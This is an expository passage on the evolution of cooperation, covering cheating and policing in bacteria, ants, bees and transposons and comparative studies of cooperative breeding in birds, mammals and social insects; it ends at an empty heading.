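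An animal can gain from raising new group members if it survives or breeds better in a larger group, a process called group augmentation. *The evolution of cooperative breeding through group augmentation*, by Kokko, Johnstone and Clutton-Brock, models how this could favour helping. Kingma (2014) separates the benefit helpers get through kin by raising young from the benefit those young may later bring them by their presence or behaviour.

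A larger group is a public good, so idle members benefit from it too. If one extra member increases the lifetime reproduction of each of ten others by 0.02 offspring, the total benefit is 0.2 offspring. A helper that rears that member gets only 0.02 of this directly. Helping is mutually beneficial if it reduces the helper's own lifetime reproduction by less than 0.02 offspring, and altruistic if it reduces it by more.

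Some helpers are also parents. Komdeur (1994), in *Experimental evidence for helping and hindering by previous offspring*, describes Seychelles warblers that begin as helpers and then breed alongside the dominant pair. Van de Crommenacker and colleagues report that about 44% of subordinate females become parents in a given year. Their study counted females as helpers whether or not they had bred, so the poor condition of some helpers may have come from laying eggs and feeding their own chicks. Non-breeding female helpers feed chicks about 23% less often than mothers, so combining the two groups can overstate both how hard helpers work and how much they lose by helping.

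## Observations of cheating and policing in wild populations

Most field studies of helpers measure what animals lose by working, but not what they lose to neighbours that work less. Although free-riders do well in models and many laboratory experiments, this does not show that they seriously threaten cooperation in the wild.

An individual that does less than its share is not necessarily a cheat. A bird that brings no food to the nest may be ill. To establish cheating, biologists have to show that the behaviour benefits the individual, harms its partners, and evolved because of that benefit. In *Cheaters must prosper*, Jones and colleagues (2015) proposed a definition based on fitness for mutualisms, mutually beneficial partnerships between species. A cheat must have higher fitness than the average member of its own species, and its partner must have lower fitness than the average for the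 partner's species.

A bumblebee that bites a hole in a flower and drinks the nectar without touching the pollen gives the plant nothing in return. But the bee is a cheat by this definition only if bees that rob flowers leave more offspring than bees that enter them normally, and if the robbed plants reproduce less than average.

### Siderophore cheats in soil and ponds

Bacteria provide some of the best evidence of cheating in nature, because biologists can collect wild strains and let them compete. Butaitė, Baumgartner and colleagues collected 315 strains of *Pseudomonas* from eight patches of soil and eight ponds on a university campus in Zurich (*Siderophore cheating and cheating resistance shape competition for iron*, 2017). About 9% of the strains made little or no pyoverdine, and 14 of the 16 communities contained such strains. Without added iron, strains that made less pyoverdine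 tended to grow less, but all of them grew well when the researchers supplied iron.

The researchers then paired eight of these non-producers with two producers each from the same community, one whose pyoverdine the non-producer could use and one whose pyoverdine it could not. When each strain grew alone, the non-producers grew worse than the producers. In mixtures, the non-producers outcompeted four of the eight producers whose pyoverdine they could use and lost to the other four. They lost badly to all eight producers whose pyoverdine they could not use.

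The four wins are good evidence that wild non-producers can gain by exploiting their neighbours. The genes also fit this explanation, since four of the eight non-producers had lost most of the genes for making pyoverdine but still had a gene for a receptor that takes it up. The other four had a complete set of genes but hardly used them, and might make more pyoverdine in other conditions. The evidence that producers lose is less direct, because the contests measured how well each strain did relative to the other, in a laboratory medium with little available iron.

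Producers can resist exploitation because pyoverdine comes in different types, and a cell needs a matching receptor to take up each one. The 16 producers in these tests made 11 types. A type that a non-producer cannot use harms it by binding iron that it might otherwise have obtained. Cheating may also maintain this variety, because a producer with a rare type should meet few cheats that can exploit it. Crozier argued that helping, by contrast, tends to eliminate variety in recognition labels.

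Butaitė and colleagues compare their results with earlier work on marine *Vibrio* bacteria, in which 60% of strains made no siderophores. Many had lost the genes for making them but kept the receptor, as we would expect of cheats. However, nobody had tested whether the non-producers won in direct competition.

### Siderophore loss in infected lungs

*Pseudomonas aeruginosa* often stops making pyoverdine during long lung infections in people with cystic fibrosis. The bacteria may be cheating, or they may no longer need pyoverdine. *Building the microbiome in health and disease* suggests that secreted products may help bacteria remodel the lung early in an infection and become less useful later.

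The two explanations predict different patterns of receptor loss. If pyoverdine had become useless, cells should lose the receptor whether or not their neighbours still made pyoverdine, whereas cheats should keep the receptor as long as there is pyoverdine to take. *Long-term social dynamics drive loss of function in pathogenic bacteria* (2015) found that cells lost the receptor only after producers had disappeared from the population, as expected of cheats.

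*Privatisation rescues function following loss of cooperation* (Andersen, Ghoul and colleagues, 2018) followed this up with 551 bacterial genomes from 64 Danish patients. In a group of young patients, non-producers appeared in 8 of 24 lineages in which some cells had begun making at least 30% more pyoverdine than the founders, but in only 4 of 21 other lineages. This fits the expectation that cheats gain most where producers make the most, but with so few cases the difference could easily change with more data.

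They also looked at what happened after pyoverdine disappeared. *P. aeruginosa* can take up haem, the iron-containing part of haemoglobin, directly through a receptor, without releasing anything that a neighbour could use. Mutations that seem to increase haem uptake arose 16 times, and in 15 cases no pyoverdine producers remained in the population. West and Griffin conclude that the bacteria still needed to scavenge iron.

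The switch to haem shows that the cells still needed iron, but if lung damage had released more haem, pyoverdine might have become a poor way to get it. Stronger evidence against this explanation is that some lineages kept making pyoverdine for more than 30 years without increasing their haem uptake, so the age of the infection does not explain the switch. Greater haem uptake also has drawbacks. In a laboratory test, a strain with one of the mutations grew better than its parent at a moderate haem concentration but worse at higher ones, perhaps because too much iron is toxic.

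Cheating is the better explanation, although nobody has measured how fast the different types reproduce inside a lung. Non-producers appeared 14 times without taking over while sampling continued. In eight other cases, samples no longer contained producers within a year of the non-producers' appearance. Where cheats took over, cooperation disappeared, but the bacteria survived by obtaining iron individually.

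### Cheating lineages in ants and bees

The ant *Pristomyrmex punctatus* has no queens. Ordinary females lay unfertilised eggs while young and work outside the nest as they get older. Some colonies also contain larger females that do little except lay eggs. Genetic tests in one Japanese population identified a lineage made up entirely of these large ants, which lived in several colonies alongside genetically different ants. The large ants lay more eggs than their nestmates, and the nestmates reproduce less where large ants are more common.

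This comes close to meeting all the requirements for cheating. The evolutionary origin of the behaviour is the least certain of them. In related species, queens are larger than workers by a similar proportion, so the cheats may have reused an old way of developing into a queen rather than evolved a new body for cheating. Still, the lineage has persisted in the same population for at least 25 years.

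Ratnieks and Wenseleers (2008), in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, describe parasitic Cape honeybee workers from South Africa that lay eggs in the colonies of another honeybee subspecies. Workers normally eat each other's eggs, but the host workers spare these, possibly because the eggs chemically resemble a queen's. Since the hosts belong to a different subspecies, this is closer to parasitism than to free-riding within a society.

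A colony full of ants that do no work cannot raise young, so the survival of *Pristomyrmex* is puzzling. In *Hostility prevents the tragedy of the commons in metapopulation with asymmetric migration*, Bairagya and Chakraborty (2023) suggest that the ants survive because they are hostile to outsiders. Roughly 1 in 100 cheats moves between colonies each generation, compared with 1 in 100,000 workers, so if residents kill many of the immigrants, most of the victims will be cheats.

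In the model, a cheat among workers has a payoff of 1.5 and a worker has 1. When nearly all the ants are cheats, a cheat gets 0 and a worker loses 0.01. Cheats are therefore ahead by 0.5 when they are rare, but by only 0.01 when they are common. Workers can recover from near disappearance if

hostility × (cheats' migration rate − workers' migration rate) > 0.01

where hostility is the chance that residents kill an immigrant. At the migration rates above, a hostility of one half gives only 0.005, and killing every immigrant gives just under 0.01. Neither would make recovery certain. But two colonies that begin with different numbers of workers and cheats can survive, because cheats drain out of the larger one, which in turn supplies workers to the other. Hostility makes this possible at lower migration rates. If cheats and workers moved equally often, no amount of hostility would save the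 colonies.

The model shows how hostility could protect cooperation even if no ant can recognise a cheat. It is weaker evidence about how the real ants survive, because the result is sensitive to the 0.01, which the researchers chose as plausible rather than measured, and the equations assume that residents lose nothing by killing immigrants.

### Why so few proven cases?

Such well-documented cheats are unusual. Jones and colleagues reviewed several of the best-studied mutualisms and found many poor partners, but very little fitness data to show that any of them were cheats. Similarly, Christina Riehl and Megan Frederickson found in 2016 that uncooperative individuals in animal societies usually have lower fitness than cooperators. According to *The Hole Truth*, individuals that give nothing back are everywhere in mutualisms, but there are relatively few convincing examples of partners that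 penalise them effectively.

Cheating may need little control because it seldom benefits the cheater. *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co-evolution model explains mutualism stability* supports this for plants and the fungi on their roots. Earlier models assumed that giving a partner anything is always costly to the giver. Without that assumption, there were many conditions in which no change in the exchange could benefit one partner and harm the other. Similarly, among the bacteria that released pyoverdine when phosphorus limited their growth, a cell that stopped would have gained nothing.

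Alternatively, cheats may be rare because control works. Watching undisturbed animals cannot settle this. Cant (2010) points out in *The role of threats in animal cooperation* that a threat that succeeds rarely has to be carried out, so effective control may leave little to observe. The best test is to see what happens when control is missing.

### Insect colonies without policing

Worker honeybees can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males. Other workers usually eat these eggs, a behaviour biologists call worker policing. To judge whether policing matters, we need to know how many workers would lay eggs without it.

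Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate this from Hamilton's rule. Suppose a colony has *e* workers that lay eggs and *w* that work, and that workers are related to each other by *r*. In a large colony without policing, most males are the sons of workers. A worker that starts laying replaces some of her nephews, related to her by *r*, with sons, related to her by 1, because a male has no father. Her gain is proportional to (1 − *r*)/*e*. But the colony loses her labour and raises fewer young queens and males, both related to her by *r*, which costs her 2*r*/*w*. The gain and the cost are equal when the share of workers that lay eggs is

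(1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*)

Relatedness between sisters depends on how many males the queen has mated with. A father has only one set of genes and passes all of it to every daughter, so full sisters are related by 0.75, while sisters with different fathers are related by only 0.25.

| Males the queen mates with | Average relatedness of workers | Predicted share that lay eggs without policing |
|---|---|---|
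| 1 | 0.75 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 10, as in honeybees | 0.3 | 54% |

In honeybee colonies with a queen, at most one worker in a thousand lays eggs. In colonies that have lost their queen, policing stops and about 40% do. This comparison does not isolate the effect of policing, because a queenless colony is dying and its workers also have less to lose by neglecting their work.

In 2006, Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared colonies with queens in nine wasp species and the honeybee. Fewer workers laid eggs in species where nestmates killed a larger proportion of worker-laid eggs. More workers laid eggs in species with higher relatedness, the opposite of what would be expected from kinship alone. In queenless colonies, however, closely related workers laid less. Ten species is a small sample, but both patterns would be hard to explain if policing had no effect.

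Control over which larvae become queens provides separate evidence. By the same kind of calculation, about 56% of female honeybee larvae should become queens if they could choose. Only about 0.01% do, because adult workers control how much food each larva gets. In *Melipona*, a genus of stingless bees, queens and workers are the same size and develop in identical sealed cells, so the adults cannot use food to control which larvae become queens. Up to 20% of females become queens, which matches the prediction for a queen that mates once. The colony needs only one or two new queens a year, and workers kill the rest.

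In these insects, selfish reproduction is rare mainly because other colony members prevent it. The workers' restraint is altruistic because they give up offspring, but relatedness alone would produce much less restraint.

The evidence from mammals and fish is more mixed. *No evidence for punishment in communally nursing female house mice* reports that females did not punish "lazy" partners in a shared nest, nor spend more time nursing to compensate for an absent partner. In *Commodity-specific punishment for experimentally induced defection in cooperatively breeding fish*, Naef and Taborsky (2020) independently limited two kinds of help in the cichlid *Neolamprologus pulcher*, whose helpers may work in return for being allowed to stay. Whether breeders punished a helper depended on which kind of help was missing, so the absence of punishment for one task is poor evidence that a species does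 not punish at all.

### Who pays for enforcement

When punishment benefits everyone but only the punisher bears the cost, individuals that don't punish can exploit those that do. Egg-eating avoids much of this problem because the workers that eat the eggs can gain from the outcome. On a scale where her own son counts as 1, a honeybee worker is related to the queen's sons by 0.5 but to another worker's sons by only 0.3 on average, so she gains by replacing her nephews with brothers. If the queen had mated only once, the worker would be related to her nephews by 0.75 and would lose by replacing them.

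Ratnieks and Wenseleers cite an analysis of more than 100 species in which worker policing was more common where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. But workers also police in some species whose queens mate once, including the European hornet. Relatedness cannot explain policing in these species, but policing may have another benefit, such as keeping nestmates at work.

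The loss from eating an egg is probably small, though nobody seems to have measured it in offspring. Other losses arise because individuals evolve ways to evade control. In the stingless bee *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, some larvae in worker-sized cells become miniature queens. These make up 86% of the queens that colonies rear but only 22% of those that head a colony, so much of the food they are fed is wasted. Some bumblebee workers end their mother's policing by killing her.

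*Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World* notes that some social wasps and ants punish others for cheating while cheating themselves. A cheat gains by punishing other cheats because that leaves more cooperators for it to exploit. This helps explain who would take on the burden of punishing, but it means that a society with effective policing can still contain cheats.

*Punishment* defines punishment as an act that leaves the punisher worse off at first, and treats cutting off benefits to a cheat as much easier to explain by evolution. Legumes are the standard example of cutting off benefits. A soybean plant feeds bacteria in nodules on its roots, and the bacteria convert nitrogen gas into compounds that the plant can use. In 2003, Toby Kiers and colleagues replaced the air around some nodules with a mixture of argon and oxygen, which left the bacteria almost no nitrogen to convert. Those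 bacteria reproduced about half as much as bacteria in normal air, apparently because the plant reduced their oxygen supply.

A plant that stops supplying an unproductive nodule saves resources, so the penalty may use very few resources beyond those needed to tell good nodules from bad. The experiment is strong evidence that soybeans can control their partners, but it doesn't show that cheats are common in soil, because the researchers took a normally helpful strain and prevented it from helping.

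### Enforcement inside the genome

Enforcement may be even more important among transposons, which are stretches of DNA that copy themselves to new places in a genome. Too many copies harm the organism that carries them. In *Cooperation, competition and enforcement in transposon evolution*, Davies, Ågren and Foster (2026) modelled two ways of copying. Some transposons produce an enzyme that can copy any member of their family, so the enzyme is a public good. Others, called LINEs, produce an enzyme that attaches to the RNA it was made from and copies only the transposon that produced it.

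Hamilton's rule shows why this matters. Suppose a genome contains *n* transposons, each of which copies at a rate *u* per generation, and one of them causes an extra copy. With a shared enzyme, the chance that the extra copy is of itself is 1/*n*. With a private enzyme, it is 1. Each extra copy lowers the host's fitness by about *u*, since harm to hosts has to balance copying for numbers to stay steady. Sexual reproduction separates the two copies after an average of two generations, so the transposon responsible bears a cost of 2*u*. Selection therefore favours faster copying while

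- *u* is less than 1/(2*n*), if the enzyme is shared;
- *u* is less than ½, if the enzyme is private.

In a genome with 1,000 transposon copies, a transposon benefits from a higher copying rate only up to 0.05% per generation if copying is shared, but up to 50% if it is private. In most simulations of private copying, the hosts died out before the rate reached 50%. When copying is shared, free-riding among the transposons protects the host. In one simulation, 9% of the transposons had stopped contributing altogether.

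Real LINEs are common and their hosts survive, so something must restrain them. To prevent extinction through harm to the host alone, Davies and colleagues had to make the combined harm 200 times larger than their best estimates. Other transposons that use the LINEs' enzyme could prevent extinction only by capturing the enzyme more than 95% of the time. In humans, the main transposon of this kind accounts for only about half of the new copies.

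Active suppression by the host worked only if it destroyed the transposons' products after they were made. When hosts only switched transposons off, selection favoured more active transposons, and suppression burdened hosts more and more until the population collapsed. Destroying the products forces a transposon to make far more RNA and protein for each successful copy. The extra burden on the host eventually outweighs what the transposon gains by copying faster, so both sides stop escalating.

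Biologists have tested the importance of suppression by disabling it. Male mice without one of the main systems for suppressing transposons cannot produce sperm, because transposons multiply in the cells that would become sperm. When researchers weakened the same system in fruit flies, transposon RNA in the ovaries rose as much as 30-fold. An animal has to spend resources on this machinery throughout its life, but it receives much of the benefit through its own fertility. This makes suppression easier to maintain than punishment that mainly benefits others.

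## Comparisons across species of how common costly help is and where it evolves

Biologists have rarely measured lifetime fitness in wild species, so nobody has directly counted the altruistic ones. Instead, they count species that show more visible behaviour, such as birds that feed chicks that are not their own, or insects whose workers seldom breed. They can then look for what these species have in common.

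### Birds and mammals with helpers

Cockburn (2006), in *Prevalence of different modes of parental care in birds*, estimated that 9% of bird species breed cooperatively, more than biologists had previously thought. In 81% of species a pair raises the young, and in 8% the mother does so alone. Ben Mocha, Woith and colleagues (2025), in *An integrative, peer‐reviewed and open‐source cooperative‐breeding database (Co‐BreeD)*, cite two other estimates for birds, 3.6% and 14%. Their figure for mammals is 3.1%, including species where several mothers care for each other's young. Lukas and Clutton-Brock (2017) counted only mammals with non-breeding helpers and found less than 1%.

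Part of this spread comes from differing definitions. Some biologists call a species cooperative if helpers attend more than 5% of broods in at least one population, while others require 10%. *Territoriality modulates the coevolution of cooperative breeding and female song in songbirds* counts birds as helpers if they incubate, brood or feed nestlings, but not if they only build nests, defend territory or feed young that have left the nest. In *Cooperation with nonfamily as a strategy for reproducing in variable climates*, Hansen Wheat, O'Connor and colleagues counted 128 species of family-living cooperative breeders when helpers at any nest were enough, but only 35 when they required helpers at more than 30% of nests.

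Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, because helping varies continuously. Helpers attend every nest in a Panamanian population of greater anis and 54% of nests in a British population of long-tailed tits. Ben Mocha and colleagues had data on more than one population for 83 species, and 13% of these species had populations both above and below the 5% threshold.

Small samples make helpers easy to miss. The median sample in the database is 40 broods for birds and 13 litters for mammals. If helpers attended 5% of litters, a biologist who watched 13 would see no helper about half the time. Ben Mocha and colleagues found evidence of help in 13–17% of the bird species and 9–30% of the mammal species that earlier datasets had classed as having none. Helping is therefore probably more common than those datasets suggested. But we can't apply these percentages to all birds and mammals, because the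 researchers began with literature about helping, and 55% of the species they classified were cooperative.

Intensive study can also lead biologists to wrongly count species as cooperative breeders. In *Occasional cooperative breeding in birds and the robustness of comparative analyses*, Griesser and Suzuki (2016) listed 864 cooperative or suspected cooperative breeders among 9,659 bird species, again about 9%. They set aside another 152 species in which biologists had seen extra birds at a nest only occasionally. Many of these, such as the blue tit and the house sparrow, are among the best-studied birds, so observers were likely to see a rare case eventually.

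Some of the odd cases of helping may be mistakes by the birds. In Japan, Griesser and Suzuki filmed a male great tit feeding the nestlings of a great spotted woodpecker about 17 times an hour, nearly twice as often as both woodpecker parents combined. The researchers note that they might have recorded him as a cooperative breeder if the nestlings had been great tits.

All these figures count help whether or not it is altruistic. In about 93% of cooperatively breeding bird species, the helpers are grown offspring that have stayed with their parents and may benefit by helping relatives. In most of the rest, unrelated helpers share in the breeding or wait for a chance to breed, so they probably benefit directly from helping. Even related helpers may recover what they lose by helping, as earlier field studies found.

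### Few origins, many ants and termites

Eusocial insects are the clearest altruists on land. They make up only about 2% of insect species but more than half of insect biomass, according to *Pervasive relaxed selection in termite genomes*.

Soil data support the contrast. In *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023) combined measurements from about 500 sites and estimated that soil arthropods have a total dry mass of about 200 million tonnes, with a plausible range of 100 to 400 million. Termites account for about 40% of this mass and ants for about 10%. By number, mites and springtails make up more than 95% of soil arthropods, and ants are estimated to make up only about 0.5%.

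This biomass comes from a small number of evolutionary origins. *Social parasitism and the molecular basis of phenotypic evolution* reports more than 14,000 eusocial species among the ants, bees and wasps. *The eusocial non-code* counts at least 11 origins in this group, six of them in bees. Eusociality also evolved once in termites and a few more times in aphids, thrips and beetles.

The total is uncertain, partly because biologists disagree about how to define eusociality. *Does haplodiploidy help drive the evolution of insect eusociality?* (2023) found eusocial species in 15 of 874 families of insects and their close relatives, across five orders. *Genomic signatures of eusocial evolution in insects* mentions at least three orders but omits aphids and thrips. Both groups have young that defend the colony, but in some species these defenders later leave and breed.

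*The eusocial non-code* and similar counts also miss some clear altruists. Turner, in *The Evolution of Cooperation and Division of Labour in Insects*, describes parasitic wasps that lay a single egg inside another insect's egg. The wasp egg divides into many genetically identical larvae, some of which become sterile soldiers that kill competitors inside the host and never become adults. The usual definitions of eusociality exclude these wasps because the colony contains only one generation, but a soldier that dies for its identical siblings is at least as altruistic as a worker ant.

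The biomass of ants and termites shows that costly help can be very successful once established, but it is little evidence of how hard that help was to establish. To study how it began, biologists have to reconstruct what the ancestors of these insects were like.

### What a family tree can show

Griesser and Suzuki list all 28 species of fairy-wrens and their closest relatives as cooperative breeders, and none of the 318 species of hummingbirds. The 28 species probably inherited helping from a common ancestor, so the comparison is closer to two pieces of evidence than to 346. If we treated every species as independent evidence, almost any difference between the two families would seem to explain helping, including the hummingbirds' nectar diet.

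Researchers use phylogenetic comparisons to try to correct for this. They take a family tree, usually built from DNA and dated with fossils, and record which living species have each trait. They fit a model of how often lineages gain and lose the traits, and use it to estimate where on the tree each change occurred. If lineages that already had one trait were more likely to gain the other, shared ancestry alone doesn't explain the association.

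Ants, bees and wasps are all haplodiploid, meaning that males develop from unfertilised eggs. Hamilton suggested in 1964 that workers might have evolved so often in these insects because haplodiploidy makes a female more closely related to her full sisters (0.75) than to her own daughters (0.5). But she is related to her brothers by only 0.25. If she helps to raise equal numbers of sisters and brothers, her average relatedness to them is 0.5, so she has no advantage over raising her own offspring.

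Eusociality occurs in 6 of 91 haplodiploid families (6.6%) and 8 of 782 others (1%), leaving out the weevils, whose one eusocial species is not haplodiploid although some of its relatives are. These counts are weaker evidence for Hamilton's suggestion that haplodiploidy favours eusociality than they appear, because most of the eusocial families are not independent cases. Five of the six haplodiploid ones are families of ants, bees and wasps, which inherited haplodiploidy from a single ancestor, and seven of the eight others are families of termites, which inherited eusociality from a single ancestor.

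*Does haplodiploidy help drive the evolution of insect eusociality?* applied three phylogenetic tests to these data. One compared four possibilities: eusociality and haplodiploidy evolved independently, eusociality depended on haplodiploidy, haplodiploidy depended on eusociality, or each depended on the other. Two of the three tests found an association and one did not. By altering the data, the researchers found that the negative result was mainly due to aphids and termites, which are eusocial but not haplodiploid.

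Even the positive results don't show that haplodiploidy causes eusociality, because most of its origins in haplodiploid species occurred among wasps and bees, whose mothers also build nests and feed their young there. Any of these shared traits could be the cause, and researchers can't identify which with a test that includes only one of them.

Reconstructions of ancestors can also conflict. *The Antiquity and Evolutionary History of Social Behavior in Bees* infers that simple eusociality arose once in the group that contains orchid bees, bumblebees, stingless bees and honeybees. The group's living lineages date back about 87 million years. But Turner cites evidence that honeybees evolved directly from solitary ancestors. Solitary lineages that might have resolved the conflict may have died out, and a tree of living bees would not include them.

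### Monogamy before workers

According to the monogamy hypothesis, helping evolves most easily where mothers have a single mate, because full siblings are on average as closely related to a helper as its own offspring would be. Each additional father lowers the average relatedness of siblings, so a helper must raise more extra siblings to make up for the offspring it forgoes.

| Males that father the young in equal shares | Average relatedness to brothers and sisters | Extra siblings needed for each offspring given up |
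|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.275 | 1.8 |

The figures are the same for birds and for ants, bees and wasps if the helper raises equal numbers of brothers and sisters. When two males father the brood, a helper has to be a third more productive at home than it would be alone.

In 2008, William Hughes and his colleagues compared the number of mates females had in 267 species of eusocial ants, bees and wasps. They reconstructed the ancestors of eight separate eusocial lineages, and in all eight the ancestral females had mated with a single male. Females with many mates appeared later, and only in lineages whose workers had already lost the ability to mate and breed independently. The hypothesis can therefore hold even though honeybee queens mate with ten or more males.

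Some biologists had proposed that close relatedness was a result of eusociality rather than a condition for it. The reconstructed order of events is good evidence against that, but weaker evidence that monogamy caused eusociality, because the comparison included only eusocial species. If solitary bees and wasps also usually mate once, monogamy can't explain why so few species evolved workers.

In 2010, Charlie Cornwallis and his colleagues compared 267 bird species, including ones that don't help, and found that cooperative breeding was associated with low promiscuity. Among the cooperative species, helping was more common where promiscuity was lower. Helpers were best at directing help to kin where promiscuity was intermediate. This makes sense, because a helper gains nothing by telling chicks apart when they are all full siblings, and has few full siblings to find when promiscuity is high.

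In mammals, Lukas and Clutton-Brock reported in 2012 that cooperative breeding had evolved only in lineages whose females lived with a single male. Only about 5% of mammal species live this way, which is a large part of why helping is rarer in mammals than in birds, where most species form pairs to raise their young.

Monogamy still leaves most of the rarity of helping unexplained. If 81% of bird species raise young in pairs and about 9% have helpers, most pair-living species have not evolved helping. Some of these birds also mate outside the pair, but in many monogamous species the young leave rather than stay to help.

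Cooperative breeding in birds seems to begin with young staying at home. Griesser, Drobniak and colleagues (2017), in *Family living sets the stage for cooperative breeding and ecological resilience*, reconstructed the evolutionary history of 3,005 bird species. In the great majority of cooperatively breeding species, the young first evolved to stay with their parents after they could feed themselves, and only later evolved to help. For a young bird that already stays for its own safety, the only added burden of helping is the work itself, so helping can start much more easily.

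Turner compared 582 species of ants, bees and wasps and found no evidence that the way a group forms predicts whether its helpers mate, so family groups don't lead in a simple way to sterility. Colony size may matter more after workers have evolved. Among 546 ant species, queens and workers differed more in those with larger colonies.

### Nests worth defending and young that need long care

Relatedness affects how much benefit is needed for helping to evolve, and ecology affects how much a helper can provide. In 1998, David Queller and Joan Strassmann described two situations in which an insect can do more good by helping than by breeding alone. They called these insects fortress defenders and life insurers.

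Fortress defenders live inside their food. Termites eat the wood around them, and social aphids and thrips live in galls, which are swellings they cause on plants. Such a nest attracts enemies, and it can support several generations, so the young have a good reason to stay. Michigan State University's *Bees and social insects* describes a similar case in a non-insect, a snapping shrimp that lives in sponges in colonies of 200 to 300 with a single breeding queen.

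Defence requires few extra traits in these conditions because a helper doesn't have to find food, remember a route or feed anyone. Some aphids, with thick skins and enlarged horns, defend the gall soon after birth. Turner reports that biologists have found specialised defenders in about 60 species.

Ants, bees and wasps are mostly life insurers. Their larvae would starve if adults didn't leave the nest to find food, which is dangerous. Suppose a wasp has a 5% chance of dying each day, and her ten larvae need food for 30 days. She has only a 21% chance of surviving that long. If all her larvae starve when she dies early, she raises about 2.1 young on average.

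In a group, surviving nestmates can finish the work of those that die. On average, the same wasp is alive for about 15 of the 30 days, long enough to do the work of raising about five young. That is more than twice as many as she would raise alone, so helping would be favoured even if her siblings had ten fathers. The calculation assumes that the group itself never dies out and that she works as hard for her siblings as for her own young. But it shows how helping can be favoured even when the wasp gives up just as many offspring of her own, because less of her work is wasted.

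Plenty of insects meet these conditions but have no workers. Many beetles live in wood, many insects live in galls, and most wasps that feed their young do so alone. *A Mid-Cretaceous Origin of Sociality in Xylocopine Bees* examines a group that has long had favourable conditions. These bees, which include carpenter bees, have lived socially since the mid-Cretaceous, roughly 100 million years ago, yet true worker castes evolved in them only twice. This is good evidence that the step from occasional helping to lifelong specialisation is difficult even when relatives already share a nest.

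Birds and mammals may stay at home because they have nowhere else to breed. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which conservationists moved Seychelles warblers from a crowded island to empty ones. At first, young birds bred in their own territories instead of helping. Jan Komdeur reported in 1992 that they began to stay and help again once the best territories had filled, although poorer ones were still vacant. Scarcity therefore depends on the quality of breeding sites as well as their number.

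Crowding explains less well which species help, since good territories are also scarce for many birds that never do. Long life may be part of the difference. If adults seldom die, territories rarely become free, and a young bird that waits for one is also likely to live long enough to use it. Philip Downing and his colleagues found in 2015 that long-lived bird lineages were more likely to evolve cooperative breeding. Promiscuous cooperative breeders were exceptionally long-lived, as we would expect if waiting for a territory had to make up for weaker benefits from helping kin.

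### Harsh climates as cause or consequence

Helpers should be most useful where conditions are poor. In 2007, Dustin Rubenstein and Irby Lovette compared African starlings and found that cooperative breeding was more common in savannas, where rainfall varies unpredictably from year to year, than in forests. Lukas and Clutton-Brock found in 2017 that mammals with non-breeding helpers tend to live where rainfall is low. They noted that mammals in dry places usually have several young at a time, which might make help more valuable, so dryness may not be the direct cause.

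*How did bird babysitting co-ops evolve?*, a news article from Washington University in St. Louis, reports the opposite pattern to the starlings' in hornbills, in which stable climates seem to have favoured cooperative breeding.

Most of these studies compared where species live now. In 2017, Cornwallis and his colleagues used a family tree of 4,707 bird species to test whether cooperation or life in harsh climates came first. Helping was more likely to evolve in relatively cool places with predictable rain, and cooperative lineages then moved into hot, unpredictable places more often than other birds did. If harsh climates caused cooperation, helping should have evolved mainly in lineages that already lived in them.

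This seriously challenges the earlier explanation, since both accounts predict the same association among living species. But the challenge depends on estimates of the climates in which ancestral species lived, which the researchers had to infer from living descendants.

Hansen Wheat and colleagues suggest that the conflict arose partly because earlier studies combined cooperation among relatives with cooperation among non-relatives. The team compared birds that cooperate with family, birds that form groups with non-relatives, and closely related species that breed in pairs. Cooperation with non-relatives was more frequent in hot places where rainfall varied between years, while cooperation within families was more frequent in hot places where temperatures were stable from year to year. The correlations were modest, between about 0.1 and 0.35 in size.

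Unrelated birds can form a group quickly after a bad season, whereas a family takes years to form and breaks apart if many members die. If this is right, non-family groups are both the form of cooperative breeding most closely tied to unpredictable rain and the least likely to be altruistic, because most of their members breed at some point.

Family and non-family cooperative breeders both lived in drier places than their pair-breeding relatives. They also seemed less restricted in the combinations of heat and rainfall they could live in. Of 15 possible correlations between climate measures, 12 were clear among pair breeders, four among family cooperators and none among non-family cooperators. Smaller samples make correlations harder to detect, and the study had 456 pair-breeding species but only 39 non-family cooperators. The researchers checked for this by reducing the pair-breeding sample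 to the size of the family group, 128 species, so the check supports the difference between pairs and families better than the one between pairs and non-family groups.

If cooperation lets birds live in harsh places, helpers should make the most difference in the worst years. Results from field studies are mixed. Bourne and colleagues cite studies of superb starlings, sociable weavers, greater anis and Seychelles warblers in which larger groups did not protect breeding from bad conditions. Larger groups did not protect breeding in pied babblers either, and their helpers incubate less in the heat. One study of meerkats found such protection, but another did not.

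White-browed sparrow-weavers are the main positive example in birds. The University of Exeter describes research on them as the best evidence so far for "altruistic bet-hedging", in which help evolves because it makes relatives' breeding more reliable when rainfall is unpredictable. Variation in breeding success slows a lineage's growth, so a helper can benefit its kin by preventing the worst failures even if it adds little in good years.

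*Temperature‐Related Changes in Avian Nestling Provisioning*, a global study of how often birds feed their nestlings, tested the prediction that cooperative breeders would cope better with heat and found evidence against it. On average, parents in cooperative species fed their young less as temperatures rose, while some pair-breeding species fed theirs more and others less. Cooperative breeders also tend to live longer and closer to the equator, so the difference may have nothing to do with helpers. A long-lived bird loses less by letting a brood fail in a hot year because it can breed again.

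Long life may therefore explain how some cooperative birds persist in harsh places even if their helpers provide no special protection there. It could also make helping more common in harsh places even if neither causes the other.

### Help in place of stored fat

Mammals can also prepare for lean periods by storing fat. Fat slows an animal down and makes it use more energy to move, so a mother should carry less if she can rely on others for food. Heldstab, van Schaik and Isler (2017), in *Getting fat or getting help?*, tested this in 87 species. They estimated fat storage from how much females' weight varied over the year, because females that store fat gain and lose a lot of weight with the seasons.

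Females varied less in weight in species where others helped with the young. This variation was most strongly associated with helpers bringing food to the young. As Heldstab and colleagues had predicted, it was not associated with mothers nursing each other's young. These mothers share their milk but bring no new food into the group, and all of them are usually spending energy on breeding at the same time.

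The results support the idea that help can replace an energy reserve, so the benefit of helping should be larger where carrying fat is a greater handicap. But the researchers had to combine food from fathers, who aren't altruists when they feed their own young, with food from other helpers, because the two often occur in the same species. The direction of causation is also uncertain, since help may benefit mothers more, and so be more likely to evolve, where they can't carry much fat for other reasons, such as living in trees.

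### Bees that gave up their workers

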